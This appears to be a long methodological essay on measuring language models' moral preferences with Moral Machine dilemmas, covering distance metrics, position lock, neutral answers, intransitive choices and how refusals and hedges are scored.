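In 2023, Takemoto asked models to choose between Case 1 and Case 2 in 50,000 written accidents, a method later studies followed. GPT-4 answered only 10,000 of them because of the cost. The study's files, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), use the same format as the Moral Machine website's records, so Takemoto could run the Moral Machine team's code on the models' answers.

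The code returns nine AMCEs for each model. To compare them with the human ones, Takemoto uses the Euclidean distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the model's effect for attribute $k$ and $h_k$ is the visitors' effect. A model that matches people on eight attributes and differs by 0.3 on the ninth has a distance of 0.3. Because the formula squares each gap, one gap of 0.6 adds as much as four gaps of 0.3.

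The four models that Takemoto tested are now of historical interest only, but they show the kind of result the procedure gives.

| Model | Strongest preferences | Some differences from people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | More lives, humans over pets, women over men | Favoured women and pedestrians more strongly |
| GPT-4 | Humans over pets, more lives, legal crossers | Weighed all three more heavily |
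| PaLM 2 | Pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, women over men | Slightly favoured fewer lives and lower status |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | More lives, higher status, passengers over pedestrians | Nearly neutral between humans and pets |

OpenAI's two GPT models came closest to people, and Google's PaLM 2 was the furthest away.

PaLM 2 had an odd, slight preference for saving fewer people, so Takemoto asked it to explain its choices in accidents where it had saved the smaller group. It often answered that its choice would "result in the death of fewer people". It gave the same explanation in dilemmas about fitness, where both groups were the same size. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but a miscount is at least as likely here as a belief that fewer people should live, and the AMCE can't distinguish between the two.

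### More models, and a trend with size

Ahmad and Takemoto repeated the procedure with 52 models, including several versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Proprietary models and open models with more than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came relatively close to people, though the closest was still about 0.6 away. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models gave particular attributes far more weight than people did.

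In the 2026 scaling study, Takemoto covered 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, some of them the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Distance fell as size rose, roughly as

$$D\propto S^{-0.10}$$

where $S$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounts for half of the variation ($R^2=0.50$), although the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates from published literature.

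Reasoning also brought models, mainly small ones, closer to people. Takemoto's fullest regression implies that it brings a one-billion-parameter model about 30% closer and a 100-billion-parameter model about 9% closer.

It is hard to say what these gains are worth without knowing which distances count as short, and a coin provides a useful reference point. Tossing a coin in every dilemma produces nine effects of zero. With the human effects listed earlier, the coin's distance from people is

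$$\sqrt{0.58^2+0.51^2+0.49^2+\dots+0.06^2}\approx 1.07$$

In the simplest of Takemoto's regressions, the typical distance from people is about 1.39 for a model with one billion parameters, 1.11 for ten billion, 0.89 for a hundred billion and 0.71 for a trillion. On this regression line, models with fewer than roughly ten or fifteen billion parameters are further from people than choosing by coin flip would be.

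A model that answered at random would have a distance of only 1.07, so random answers can't explain a distance of 1.39. Small models must be weighting one or more factors heavily, either in the opposite direction to people or in the same direction but much more strongly.

### One respondent and an average of millions

Takemoto suggests that models make more uncompromising decisions than people because training rewards confident predictions. He also suspects that Western training data exaggerate some values. Both explanations may be right, but part of the difference would appear even if a model held the same views as a typical person.

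The human effects are averages over visitors who disagreed. For example, if 56% of visitors always saved women and 44% always saved men, the gender effect would be 0.12, the published value. A model that always saved women would look about eight times too extreme compared with that average, even though it would answer exactly as more than half of the visitors did.

Repeated answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one visitor than a survey of a population. It would be fairer to see where the model falls among individual visitors, but the Moral Machine has too few answers from each visitor for that. Takemoto values the framework for capturing the variety of human preferences, but the distance uses only nine averages, which don't show how much people disagreed.

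An experiment in *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) fits this explanation. Dropout means switching off randomly chosen parts of a neural network, and developers normally use it only in training. The researchers left it on while models answered Moral Machine dilemmas, and the models' agreement with people improved significantly. Dropout also added uncertainty, mostly because the differently disrupted versions of a network disagreed with each other, while each version's confidence in its answer stayed about the same. Averaging answers across versions that disagree produces milder preferences than a single version has, so agreement with people could have improved without any version's values becoming more humanlike.

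### What the distance rewards

Ahmad and Takemoto give rounded human effects of 0.1 for gender, 0.2 for fitness, 0.3 for social status and 0.5 for age. Suppose that a model gives these four features no weight at all and matches people exactly on the other five attributes. Its distance is

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2+0.3^2+0.5^2}=\sqrt{0.39}\approx 0.62$$

Rounding makes little difference to the distance, which is 0.63 with the effects to two decimals (0.12, 0.16, 0.35 and 0.49). Ahmad and Takemoto give the human gender effect as 0.3 elsewhere in their text, which would raise the distance to 0.69, but the original result supports the lower figure.

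So the best possible score for a model that ignores all four features is about the same as that of the closest real model among the 52. Yet majorities in Bigman and Gray's first two studies wanted cars to ignore those features when given that option. A model would score better on this measure if it favoured executives over homeless people as strongly as the visitors did under forced choice, even though equal treatment was the most common choice on status among those who used the website's sliders.

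Age accounts for about 60% of the squared distance in this example, and it is also the feature with the weakest support for equal treatment. A model that matched people on age and ignored only gender, fitness and status would still be 0.40 away, a considerable penalty for ignoring three features that large majorities want ignored.

The next table puts some other imaginary models on the same scale.

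| How the imaginary model answers | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin in 63% of dilemmas, otherwise saves the side that visitors favoured | 0.57 |
| Ignores age, gender, fitness and status, matches people on the rest | 0.63 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 1.07 |
| Saves humans over pets and more lives over fewer, otherwise stays on course | 1.15 |
| Always saves the side that visitors favoured | 1.65 |

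The last model saves humans, the larger group, the young, people of higher status, the fit and women whenever a dilemma targets one of these attributes. These preferences never compete because of how the dilemmas are built. A gender dilemma sets each female character against her male counterpart, and a dilemma about numbers sets a group against the same group plus at least one more character, as Awad and colleagues explain in their supplementary information. The model can therefore have an effect of 1 on all six attributes at once, with the random background features averaging out to zero. It never favors the opposite side from the visitors on a targeted attribute, but the distance measure ranks it well below a coin flip.

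If the same model picks between the two answers at random in 63% of dilemmas, all six effects shrink to 0.37 and it moves to the top of the table, even though its preferences haven't changed and it has become much less reliable. It would also rank above the closest of the 52 real models.

The fourth row is a simple policy for anyone who thinks that personal features should not count among humans. Its figure assumes that the six kinds of targeted dilemma are equally common. The policy does worse than the coin mainly because it stays on course in four of the six kinds, which gives it an intervention effect of 0.67, compared with 0.06 for visitors. It also always makes the same choice in each of the other two kinds, while visitors made exceptions.

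This does not show that the real models with short distances got them by chance. Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether a shorter distance means better moral judgement in practice. The nine effects are more informative than the distance computed from them, because they show whether a model that differs from people favours the other side, favours the same side more strongly or ignores the attribute.

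### Models that always give the same letter

A model can produce an effect near zero without responding to the dilemma at all. Researchers usually swap the order of the options in half the trials so that a habit of picking the first or second one can't favour either outcome. The Moral Machine website also placed its two pictures on the left and right at random. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows that this precaution can hide such a habit, since a model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time.

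Their study used 18 dilemmas that involved no deaths. Many were about ordinary workplace conflicts, such as confidentiality against care or consistency against mercy. The prompts were in Korean and required a single letter, A or B. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times, with the labels swapped in half of the draws. A model that always answered "B" would therefore choose mercy 20 times and consistency 20 times, just as if it had found the two values equally important.

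Position lock occurs when a model gives the same letter regardless of which value it stands for. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 draws. Each value was labeled "B" in half of the draws, so the model chose each value half the time. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, switched letters when the labels were swapped and chose the same value 93% of the time.

Researchers often summarise such answers with a concentration index, which is meant to show how firmly a model commits itself:

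$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}2\,\lvert P_j-0.5\rvert$$

$P_j$ is the share of draws in which the model chose the first of the two values in dilemma $j$, and $n$ is the number of dilemmas. The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same value within each dilemma and 0 if it chooses each value half the time in every dilemma. Fable 5's 93% contributes 0.86 and Opus's 50% contributes 0, so a reader who saw only the index would call Opus neutral on this question.

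Won and colleagues detected the lock by comparing letters instead of values. They counted a dilemma as locked if the letter the model chose more often was the same under both orders. They then measured three models again through other forms of access.

| Model | Measure | First measurement | Direct connection | Direct connection, reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Share of dilemmas locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
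| Opus 4.8 | Concentration index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5 | Share of dilemmas locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 5 | Concentration index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Share of dilemmas locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Concentration index | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

The two Claude models were first measured through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers, and DeepSeek through a general-purpose program for running AI agents. DeepSeek has no middle value because it returned empty answers when it could not reason before answering.

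At first, DeepSeek answered "B" in 95% of draws and was locked on all 18 dilemmas, which made it look almost perfectly neutral, with an index of 0.06. With reasoning enabled, its index rose to 0.63. Opus was at first locked on 11 dilemmas. It had fairly firm preferences on the other seven, where it responded to the content and its index was 0.62.

Won and colleagues claim only that a low index can't be interpreted until a researcher has ruled out position lock, and DeepSeek's results are enough to establish that. They don't regard the later figures as the models' true values. It is less clear why the figures changed. Won and colleagues describe the three conditions as allowing progressively more reasoning, but Opus's index rose only between the first two, and reasoning was off in both. Even in the third condition, at the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned in only 17.6% of draws. Something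 else about the first program, such as its hidden instructions to the model, must have contributed.

The lock also varies with the model and the language of the prompt. The later Claude Opus 5 was locked on three of the 18 dilemmas in Korean, but on at most one in English, whatever the effort setting.

### Why the correlation is nearly perfect

Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the concentration index have a correlation of −0.986. This looks like a remarkable discovery about language models, but most of it follows from the definitions. A locked dilemma has $P_j$ close to 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index. If $L$ is the share of locked dilemmas and $c$ the average concentration on the others, then

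$$C\approx(1-L)\,c$$

Since $c$ can't exceed 1, the index can't rise much above $1-L$. For Opus, this ceiling is 0.39 and the index was 0.34. All the models except DeepSeek reached between 82% and 100% of their ceilings, so they lie close to a falling straight line. DeepSeek's index of 0.06 is slightly above its ceiling of zero because the model wasn't perfectly locked. The correlation is −0.991 even without the four Anthropic models, as expected if it comes from the formula. Won and colleagues also make this point about the formula, and base their argument on the repeated measurements instead.

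A model that chose between the two letters with equal probability would sometimes give the same majority letter under both orders by chance, and the dilemma would count as locked. With 20 draws in each order, the probability of this is 0.339, or about six dilemmas in 18. DeepSeek's 18 locked dilemmas and Opus's 11 are too many to attribute to chance, but Sonnet's nine are not, and Won and colleagues leave Sonnet's case undecided.

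### How a lock would affect Moral Machine results

Won and colleagues' rates of position lock can't be applied to the earlier studies, because they did not use the Moral Machine's dilemmas and the earlier studies asked for "Case 1" or "Case 2". But the effect of a given rate can still be calculated. If a study randomises which outcome comes first, a model that always picks the same position has an effect of zero on all nine attributes and is 1.07 away from people, the same distance as the coin. A model locked in 30% of its answers has effects 70% as large as they would otherwise be. Models' effects are often larger than people's, so a partial lock could make a model look more human.

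Takemoto's printed example describes staying on course as Case 1 and swerving as Case 2. If a study always used that order instead of randomising it, a model that answered "Case 1" every time would appear to follow a principle of never swerving, whoever was in the way.

If the order of the answers is random, a partial lock can shrink an effect but can't reverse it. It is therefore safer to report which side a model favours than how strongly. Won and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they compare models with each other. Two locked models could not have disagreed as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which favoured opposite sides in ten of the 18 dilemmas, each more than ten percentage points from an even split.

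### How far the forced answers move

Even a model that reads the options may answer differently when something unrelated to the dilemma changes. When Won and colleagues added a general set of instructions, of the kind developers give to AI agents, before the question, Opus 4.8's choice probabilities moved by an average of 17 percentage points and Sonnet 5's by 13. Translating the dilemmas from Korean into English moved the probabilities of eight models by 15 to 26 points on average and changed two to six of the 18 majority choices.

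A single number for how much a model weighs gender therefore depends on the prompt, the language and how the model was accessed, as well as on the model itself. People are also sensitive to wording, as the gap between Bigman and Gray's two equal-treatment options shows, but their answers don't normally depend on which program delivers the survey.

Forced answers can also contradict each other within one set of conditions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models which of two Moral Machine characters should be sacrificed. They tested every pair among 50 characters in both orders, with four versions of the prompt. For three of the characters, the preferences of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fit no single ranking. The model tended to sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the male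 executive rather than the old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the male athlete.

A few such circles could arise by chance, so Chawla and colleagues tested a condition that choices must satisfy if they come from one ranking with ordinary random noise. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models violated this condition more than noise could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, and the violations remained when the researchers held the prompt and the option order fixed.

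They propose that each model mixes several rankings, each consistent in itself, and draws on one of them for any given answer. Their statistical model extends Bradley and Terry's:

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Each ranking has its own scores $\theta$ and its own probability $\alpha$ of choosing by coin toss. The mixture was often better than a single ranking at predicting answers held out from fitting. On the Moral Machine task, it needed the equivalent of 1.0 rankings for Google's Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for human choices, 3.9 for gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

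The largest of these numbers is the least reliable, because the method became less accurate with five rankings when Chawla and colleagues tested it on artificial data. A respondent can also produce circles without switching between rankings, for example by comparing an athlete with an executive on one feature and an executive with an old woman on another. In both cases, averaging all the answers hides the conflict. Chawla and colleagues found that two models can agree on average even when their underlying rankings differ.

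### What a near-zero weight can mean

A model with a gender effect near zero, such as 0.01, may be impartial about gender. It could also be answering at random, always returning the same letter, or favouring women in some dilemmas and men in others. Researchers can distinguish most of these cases by presenting each dilemma several times and swapping the answer labels.

| Source of the near-zero gender effect | Same dilemma repeated | Labels swapped | Effects of other attributes |
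|---|---|---|---|
| A rule such as saving more lives and otherwise staying on course | Same outcome | Same outcome, new letter | Some are large |
| Random answers | Outcome varies | Outcome varies | All near zero |
| Position lock | Same outcome | Same letter, other outcome | All near zero if order is random |
| Women favoured in some dilemmas, men in others | Same outcome | Same outcome, new letter | Any size |

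The fourth source looks the same as the first until a researcher estimates the gender effect separately for different kinds of accident. A model may also read the options but misunderstand them, as with PaLM 2. A researcher can check for this by asking a factual question about the accident, such as which group is larger.

The second row is ambiguous, and repeating the question doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A model that chooses at random because it considers the victims equal would give the same answers as one that chooses at random for no reason. The only allowed answers, "Case 1" and "Case 2", don't show why the model chose at random.

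## How language models answer when they may say equal or it depends

Offering a third answer can show whether a model that seems neutral under forced choice would choose neutrality if allowed. When *Mind the Gap* added "Equal" and "Depends" to the usual two answers, many of its 24 models picked one of the new answers most of the time. This can leave researchers with only a few choices between the original two answers, which may be enough to show whether a model favours women over men but are far too few to rank 16 values.

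### Sixteen values, asked about in two ways

The study's dilemmas set values such as privacy and truthfulness against each other, rather than one victim against another. The 16 values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. In one part of the study, models answer abstract questions, such as which of two values should take priority when they conflict. Every pair appears in both orders and in five wordings, which makes 1,200 questions per model. The share of comparisons that each value wins gives the model's stated ranking.

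The other part uses 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system, for example one that monitors a clinical trial, and chooses between two actions. Each action has labels for the values that support it. If the model chooses to report a lie, truthfulness wins and the values that support keeping quiet, such as care, lose. The researchers turn these wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and call the result the revealed ranking.

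They compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_v d_v^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_v$ is the difference between value $v$'s positions in the two rankings, and $n$ is 16. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

When models had to take a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings of values varied widely. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2, which means that a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about six places. When models could give neutral answers in the abstract comparisons only, the correlation rose markedly, to about 0.7 for Llama, where the typical difference is between three and four places. When they could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many models.

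### What the neutral answers may mean

In the abstract comparisons, the neutrality rate ranged from 48.2% for the most decisive model to 100%. A model picking at random among the four letters would give a neutral answer half the time, so the lower figure is unremarkable by itself. In the dilemmas, the Llama models mostly kept choosing an action, while versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gave neutral answers almost every time.

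"Depends" is a reasonable answer to an abstract question such as whether privacy should come before protection, because that does depend on the case. In one of the five wordings, this option reads "cannot say without more details". A dilemma supplies those details, so answering "depends" to one is closer to declining to choose.

Some neutral answers may reflect an option's position rather than a judgement. The two values swapped places in the abstract questions, but "Equal" was always answer C and "Depends" was always D. A model that always chose D because of its position would have a neutrality rate of 100%, and swapping the values could not reveal that bias.

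### Why the correlation rises and then falls

Under forced choice, a model has to put one value first even where it would have answered "Depends", and that answer counts as much as a firm one. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions. Suppose that an imaginary model has a firm view in 50 of the questions about truthfulness and 50 of those about creativity, and that some habit unrelated to its priorities decides the rest:

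| Value | Wins among 50 firm answers | Wins among 100 tie-breaks | Forced win rate | Win rate without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 40 | 35 | 50% | 80% |
| Creativity | 15 | 65 | 53% | 30% |

When the model must choose between the two values, it ranks creativity slightly above truthfulness. When it may give neutral answers and the researchers discard them, truthfulness ranks far above creativity. If the model's firm priorities also guide its choices in the dilemmas, the second ranking will match those choices better.

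This explanation works only if models break ties differently in the two parts of the study. If the same slight preference decided close cases in both parts, removing it from one would make the rankings less alike. The correlation rose instead, which suggests that many forced answers to the abstract questions come from the questions' wording or format.

Discarding neutral answers from the dilemmas leaves too few choices to rank a model's priorities. The researchers excluded models with a neutrality rate above 99%, but a model just under that limit has only about 30 of 3,000 choices left. Those choices also aren't a random sample. A model may choose a side mainly when one action is obviously better, and its choices would then reflect the dilemmas more than its priorities.

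Two unrelated rankings of 16 values can easily have a correlation anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 by chance. Correlations near zero are therefore expected with so little data, and they don't show that models act against their stated values. Llama's original correlation of 0.2 is also within this range, while 0.7 is well outside it.

The permitted answers also change the apparent effect of capability. The researchers had scores for 16 of the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. More capable models had more similar rankings only when neutral answers were allowed in the abstract part alone ($\rho=0.58$, $p=0.02$). The relationship was slightly negative with forced choice throughout and almost exactly zero with neutral answers allowed throughout. The positive result is fragile, since an ordinary correlation on the same data is 0.42 and not statistically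 significant.

### Turning the ranking into an instruction

The researchers also put each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas and told it always to follow the higher-ranked value. A few small models' choices then matched their rankings slightly better, but many other models' choices, including those of all the Claude models, matched less well. The researchers suggest that the ranking may interfere with how a model already decides.

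The instruction also left out the models' "Equal" and "Depends" answers, which each model had given in at least 48.2% of cases. Each ranking used only the comparisons in which a model had taken a side. The instruction to follow a strict order from 1 to 16 tells the model to ignore the circumstances on which the omitted answers depended.

*Mind the Gap* takes the high neutrality rates as a sign that many models have no clear ordering of values in concrete situations. This would count against the claim it cites from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. But a neutral answer shows only that a model doesn't report an ordering when it can give another answer. Similarly, people in Bigman and Gray's research who supported equal treatment still mostly saved the woman when they were forced to choose.

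### A kidney for a man or a woman

A question about who should receive a scarce kidney is closer to the dilemmas about victims. It describes a patient with severe kidney disease and a well-matched donor, then asks whether "the male" or "the female" should receive the transplant. Nothing else distinguishes the two. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) put this and similar questions to 19 open-weight models, with and without the answer "Prefer not to answer". They asked each question in both orders and collected 25 answers each time.

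The parity gap measures preference as the share of choices for one side minus the share for the other. The gender effect in a survey that always pairs a woman with a man is calculated the same way.

The kidney question comes from DiscrimEvalGen, a benchmark of decisions that benefit whoever is chosen. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between a man and a woman, it chose the woman about 89% of the time, a parity gap of 77 points. When it could decline to choose, it did so in 91.9% of its answers. Bigman and Gray's respondents showed the same pattern when asked about men and women.

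The formula used for Bigman and Gray's supporters of equal treatment can also be applied to the model's answers. At least 88% of the answers that would have been "Prefer not to answer" must have gone to the woman under forced choice. However, declining to answer is not the same as recommending that a hospital treat the patients equally, and these repeated answers come from one model rather than a population of people.

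The preference for one sex also depended on having to compare a man and a woman directly. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked about each in separate yes-or-no questions, Llama's gap shrank to less than one point. Its forced-choice gap fell from 77 to 24 points when they left out the instruction to reason step by step. However, a model that answers immediately may also rely more on an option's position, which would shrink the gap by itself.

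### Does declining mean having no preference?

Llama 3.1 70B leans more strongly than is typical. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B declined about as often on the same benchmark, in 96.1% of its answers, but its forced-choice gap was only about 3 points. The two models would have seemed much alike to a researcher who knew only how often they declined.

Marcuzzi and colleagues ran the comparison on four other benchmarks as well. The table covers gender and the ten models in their main analysis.

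| Benchmark | What the model has to decide | Share of neutral answers | Models whose gap moved by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Which of two sentences is odder | 0.4–19.6% | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | The same, with sentences from Reddit | 0.5–43.6% | 4 of 10 |
| BBQ | Who was the secretary, with no evidence either way | 80.5–99.7% | 9 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should receive a benefit | 38.4–98.0% | 6 of 10 |
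| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who wrote an abusive message | 0–84.0% | 3 of 10 |

They conclude that allowing a neutral answer rarely changes the gap by more than five points, and that the choices a model still makes closely resemble its forced choices. This fits the StereoSet results, but across the whole table the gap changed by at least five points in 23 of 50 cases. These larger changes were all increases on RedditBias and the abusive messages, and all reductions on BBQ.

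The reductions on BBQ are partly a product of the scoring, which treats a prompt as perfectly balanced if none of its 25 answers takes a side. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama declined in 99.5% of its BBQ answers, and its gap fell from 24.2 points under forced choice to 8.2. At most about one prompt in eight can therefore contain a choice. For the overall gap to reach 8.2 points, those prompts must have had an average gap of at least 60, so the remaining choices were more lopsided than the forced ones.

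A high rate of declining is least informative on BBQ. The benchmark is public and normally includes a neutral answer, which is correct when the text gives no evidence, so models may have learned the format in training. Marcuzzi and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

They also ranked all 19 models by how often they declined and by the size of their gap. The two rankings were significantly related on three of the five benchmarks, but never strongly. For BBQ they report almost no relationship (−0.09 on Kendall's rank correlation), which is hard to reconcile with the percentages they published for gender. Those imply a correlation of about −0.64, so models that declined more tended to have smaller gaps. Some of that correlation comes from the scoring itself, so a fairer test compares the rate of declining with the gap under forced choice. That correlation is only about −0.27, which could be chance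 with 19 models. Their warning against treating frequent neutral answers as proof of fairness therefore still holds.

### Few choices can show a lean but not a ranking

These results are compatible with the collapse in *Mind the Gap*, because detecting a lean requires much less data than establishing a ranking. Suppose a model gives neutral answers to 95% of 3,000 questions, which leaves 150 choices. If every question sets a woman against a man and 120 of the choices favour the woman, the lean is clear. If the questions instead compare 16 values, the 150 choices are spread over 120 possible pairs, or just over one choice per pair on average.

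Either situation could arise in a study of victim dilemmas. If a model mostly gave neutral answers, the study could probably still show which gender it favours when it does choose. Estimating the effects of nine separate attributes would be difficult, and ranking the Moral Machine's twenty characters would be harder still. Any findings would apply only to the dilemmas in which the model made a choice.

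### Asking a model to draw lots

If a model declines to rank a man and a woman, the hospital still needs a way to choose between them. Drawing lots is the obvious way, but a model may not be able to do this by itself. When Marcuzzi and colleagues told models to answer at random, Llama 3.1 70B still chose the woman about 86% of the time on the benchmark that includes the kidney question.

The researchers' conclusion that most models respond "anything but randomly" fits the older models better than the newer ones. On the question of which sentence is odder, the gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 65 points to 3, and the gap for Qwen3.6 35B went from 57 points to 5 in the other direction. Both still blamed men for the abusive messages more often than women, but by 15 and 22 points instead of more than 80. A gap near zero could also come from a model that always picks the option in the same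 position, since the researchers average over both orders. For a fair lottery, a program should draw the number, and the model should at most carry out the result.

### Users who have no preference

Another way to study indifference is to have a model choose for a user who has no preference. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked models to choose on behalf of imaginary users. In one example, the user likes or dislikes risk but has no preference between vivid and muted colours, and the model picks either a vivid tangerine or a muted pewter phone case.

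Ren and colleagues require only that the split between choices stay the same when the user's attitude to risk changes. This requirement resembles Gert's definition of impartiality. They don't require an even split, because someone with no preference might always take the first case on the shelf.

The models often failed this test. Ren and colleagues counted a failure whenever the probability of choosing a given option moved by more than 15 percentage points. Five open-weight models failed between 37.7% and 76.3% of the 477 test cases in which the user had no preference, but at most 3.6% of cases in which the prompt gave the user a definite preference. The 477 cases reuse only 40 questions, but results were similar on 160 new questions, where the models failed 51–81% of cases without a user preference.

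In a separate task, the models had to report which preference the prompt described. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and new question, they did so with at least 90% accuracy, but their choices still shifted by more than the limit. A model can thus correctly report that a user is indifferent and still choose as if the user had a preference.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how that can happen. Let $b$ be the push that a stated colour preference gives towards the vivid case, and $r$ the pull from the description of the user's attitude to risk:

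$$P(\text{vivid})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+r)}}$$

With a strong colour preference, say $b=6$, changing $r$ from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 99.3% to 99.9%. With no preference ($b=0$), the same change raises it from 27% to 73%. Ren and colleagues found that, for colour questions, definite preferences pushed the answer by about 6 to 37 on this scale and also weakened the pull. A statement of no preference added almost nothing to either side, so an irrelevant pull could decide the answer.

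They tested this by interfering with attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier parts of a text. Blocking attention to the description of risk while the models compared the two cases cut the shifts by 72–88%, and the models still reported the user's indifference correctly. But it also weakened their responses to questions that really were about risk.

Letting models say they were indifferent didn't stop their choices from shifting in some tests. With OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the effect of the user's attitude to risk on answers to questions about risk fell to 13% to 29% of its original size.

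This study is about a user's indifference as described in a prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model is itself indifferent between two victims. It does give researchers a reason to distrust impartiality tests that tell a model age or gender doesn't matter and then force it to choose, because the model may repeat the rule correctly and still favour a child.

### Preferences that leave a question open

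Sometimes a person's stated preferences aren't enough to tell which option they would choose. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models identify such cases. Suppose someone ranks four items from A, the best, to D, the worst. The ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have A and D or B and C, because they might care most about getting the best item or about avoiding the worst.

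All four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b) almost always favoured the bundle with the best item, even when it contained one item and the alternative contained twenty. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. In a forced-choice study, such an unstated rule would be hard to distinguish from a real preference because it gives the same answer every time.

A preference is undetermined when nobody has said how the person compares the options. This differs from a tie, in which the person regards them as equally good, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information, not "equal". Models gave this answer more often when Hosseini and colleagues provided a list of answers that included it, though the size of the increase varied by task.

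In one task, the models had to decide whether a chain of stated comparisons linked two items, as when A beats B and B beats C. The extra answer helped Gemini recognise cases without a chain, but Claude also began to choose it when a chain gave a definite answer. In problems of matching people with partners or goods, ties can make a fully satisfactory solution impossible. Telling models they could report that no solution existed helped them spot these cases, but they also reported this for solvable problems.

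Researchers who add an equal-treatment answer to victim dilemmas would need to check for the same overuse. They could include cases where few people dispute the answer, such as saving five people instead of one when nothing else differs. A model that still answers "Equal" in these cases may be choosing that answer regardless of the question.

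## How refusals and hedges are scored

Takemoto put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models in 2023 and measured the share of replies that clearly picked "Case 1" or "Case 2". He calls this share the valid response rate.

| Model | Dilemmas | Valid replies | Valid response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50,000 | 47,457 | 94.9% |
| GPT-4 | 10,000 | 9,502 | 95.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 50,000 | 49,989 | Almost 100% |
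| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 50,000 | 39,836 | 79.7% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | – | – | About 0% |

Takemoto excluded replies that made no clear choice, and he dropped the larger Llama 2 from the results because it hardly ever chose. He suggests that some models, such as the smaller Llama 2, may approach certain dilemmas more cautiously. The rate of clear choices alone can't show this, because it treats all other replies alike. The 10,164 missing answers could be objections to the question, discussions with no conclusion or gibberish.

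### What models write instead of choosing

When the prompt in the woman-or-man case asks for "1" or "2", replies that don't clearly pick either number fall into at least six kinds.

| Kind of reply | Invented example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that." | The model won't answer this prompt. It says nothing about women or men. |
| Hedge without a lean | "Some people would swerve and others wouldn't. It depends on your values." | The model can list considerations, which may or may not balance. |
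| Hedge with a lean | "There's no right answer, but if I had to choose, I'd save the woman." | A preference, perhaps a weak one |
| Call for equal treatment | "Gender shouldn't decide who dies." | Impartiality about gender, without a decision rule |
| Way out of the dilemma | "The car should scrape along the barrier until it stops." | The model rejects the premise that someone must die, or has missed it. |
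| Unreadable reply | "1 2 1 2 the car the" | A technical fault, or a model that can't follow the instructions |

Real replies are harder to sort than the table suggests. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on MoralChoice, a survey of 1,367 short moral scenarios. Some replies began with a statement that an AI can't make such decisions, then gave a preference anyway. Some small models wrote "I cannot..." because they were copying part of the instructions, often followed by random text. The study didn't count those replies as refusals, but it did count PaLM 2's empty replies. Both decisions are sensible, but a program that searched for "I cannot" would have counted the copied text as refusals and missed the empty replies.

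A hedge can also contain a conditional answer. In an example from *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT whether loud shouting is moral. It replied that shouting can be moral if it expresses emotion without harming anyone, but violates a moral principle if it harms people. The researchers classed this reply as neutral and filtered such replies out. In a dilemma that states who will be harmed, the same kind of reply might settle the question.

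Other replies only look like refusals. The scoring rule in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flagged 121 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals. In 118 of them, the model had discussed the dilemma and declined only to place a moral question on a numerical scale.

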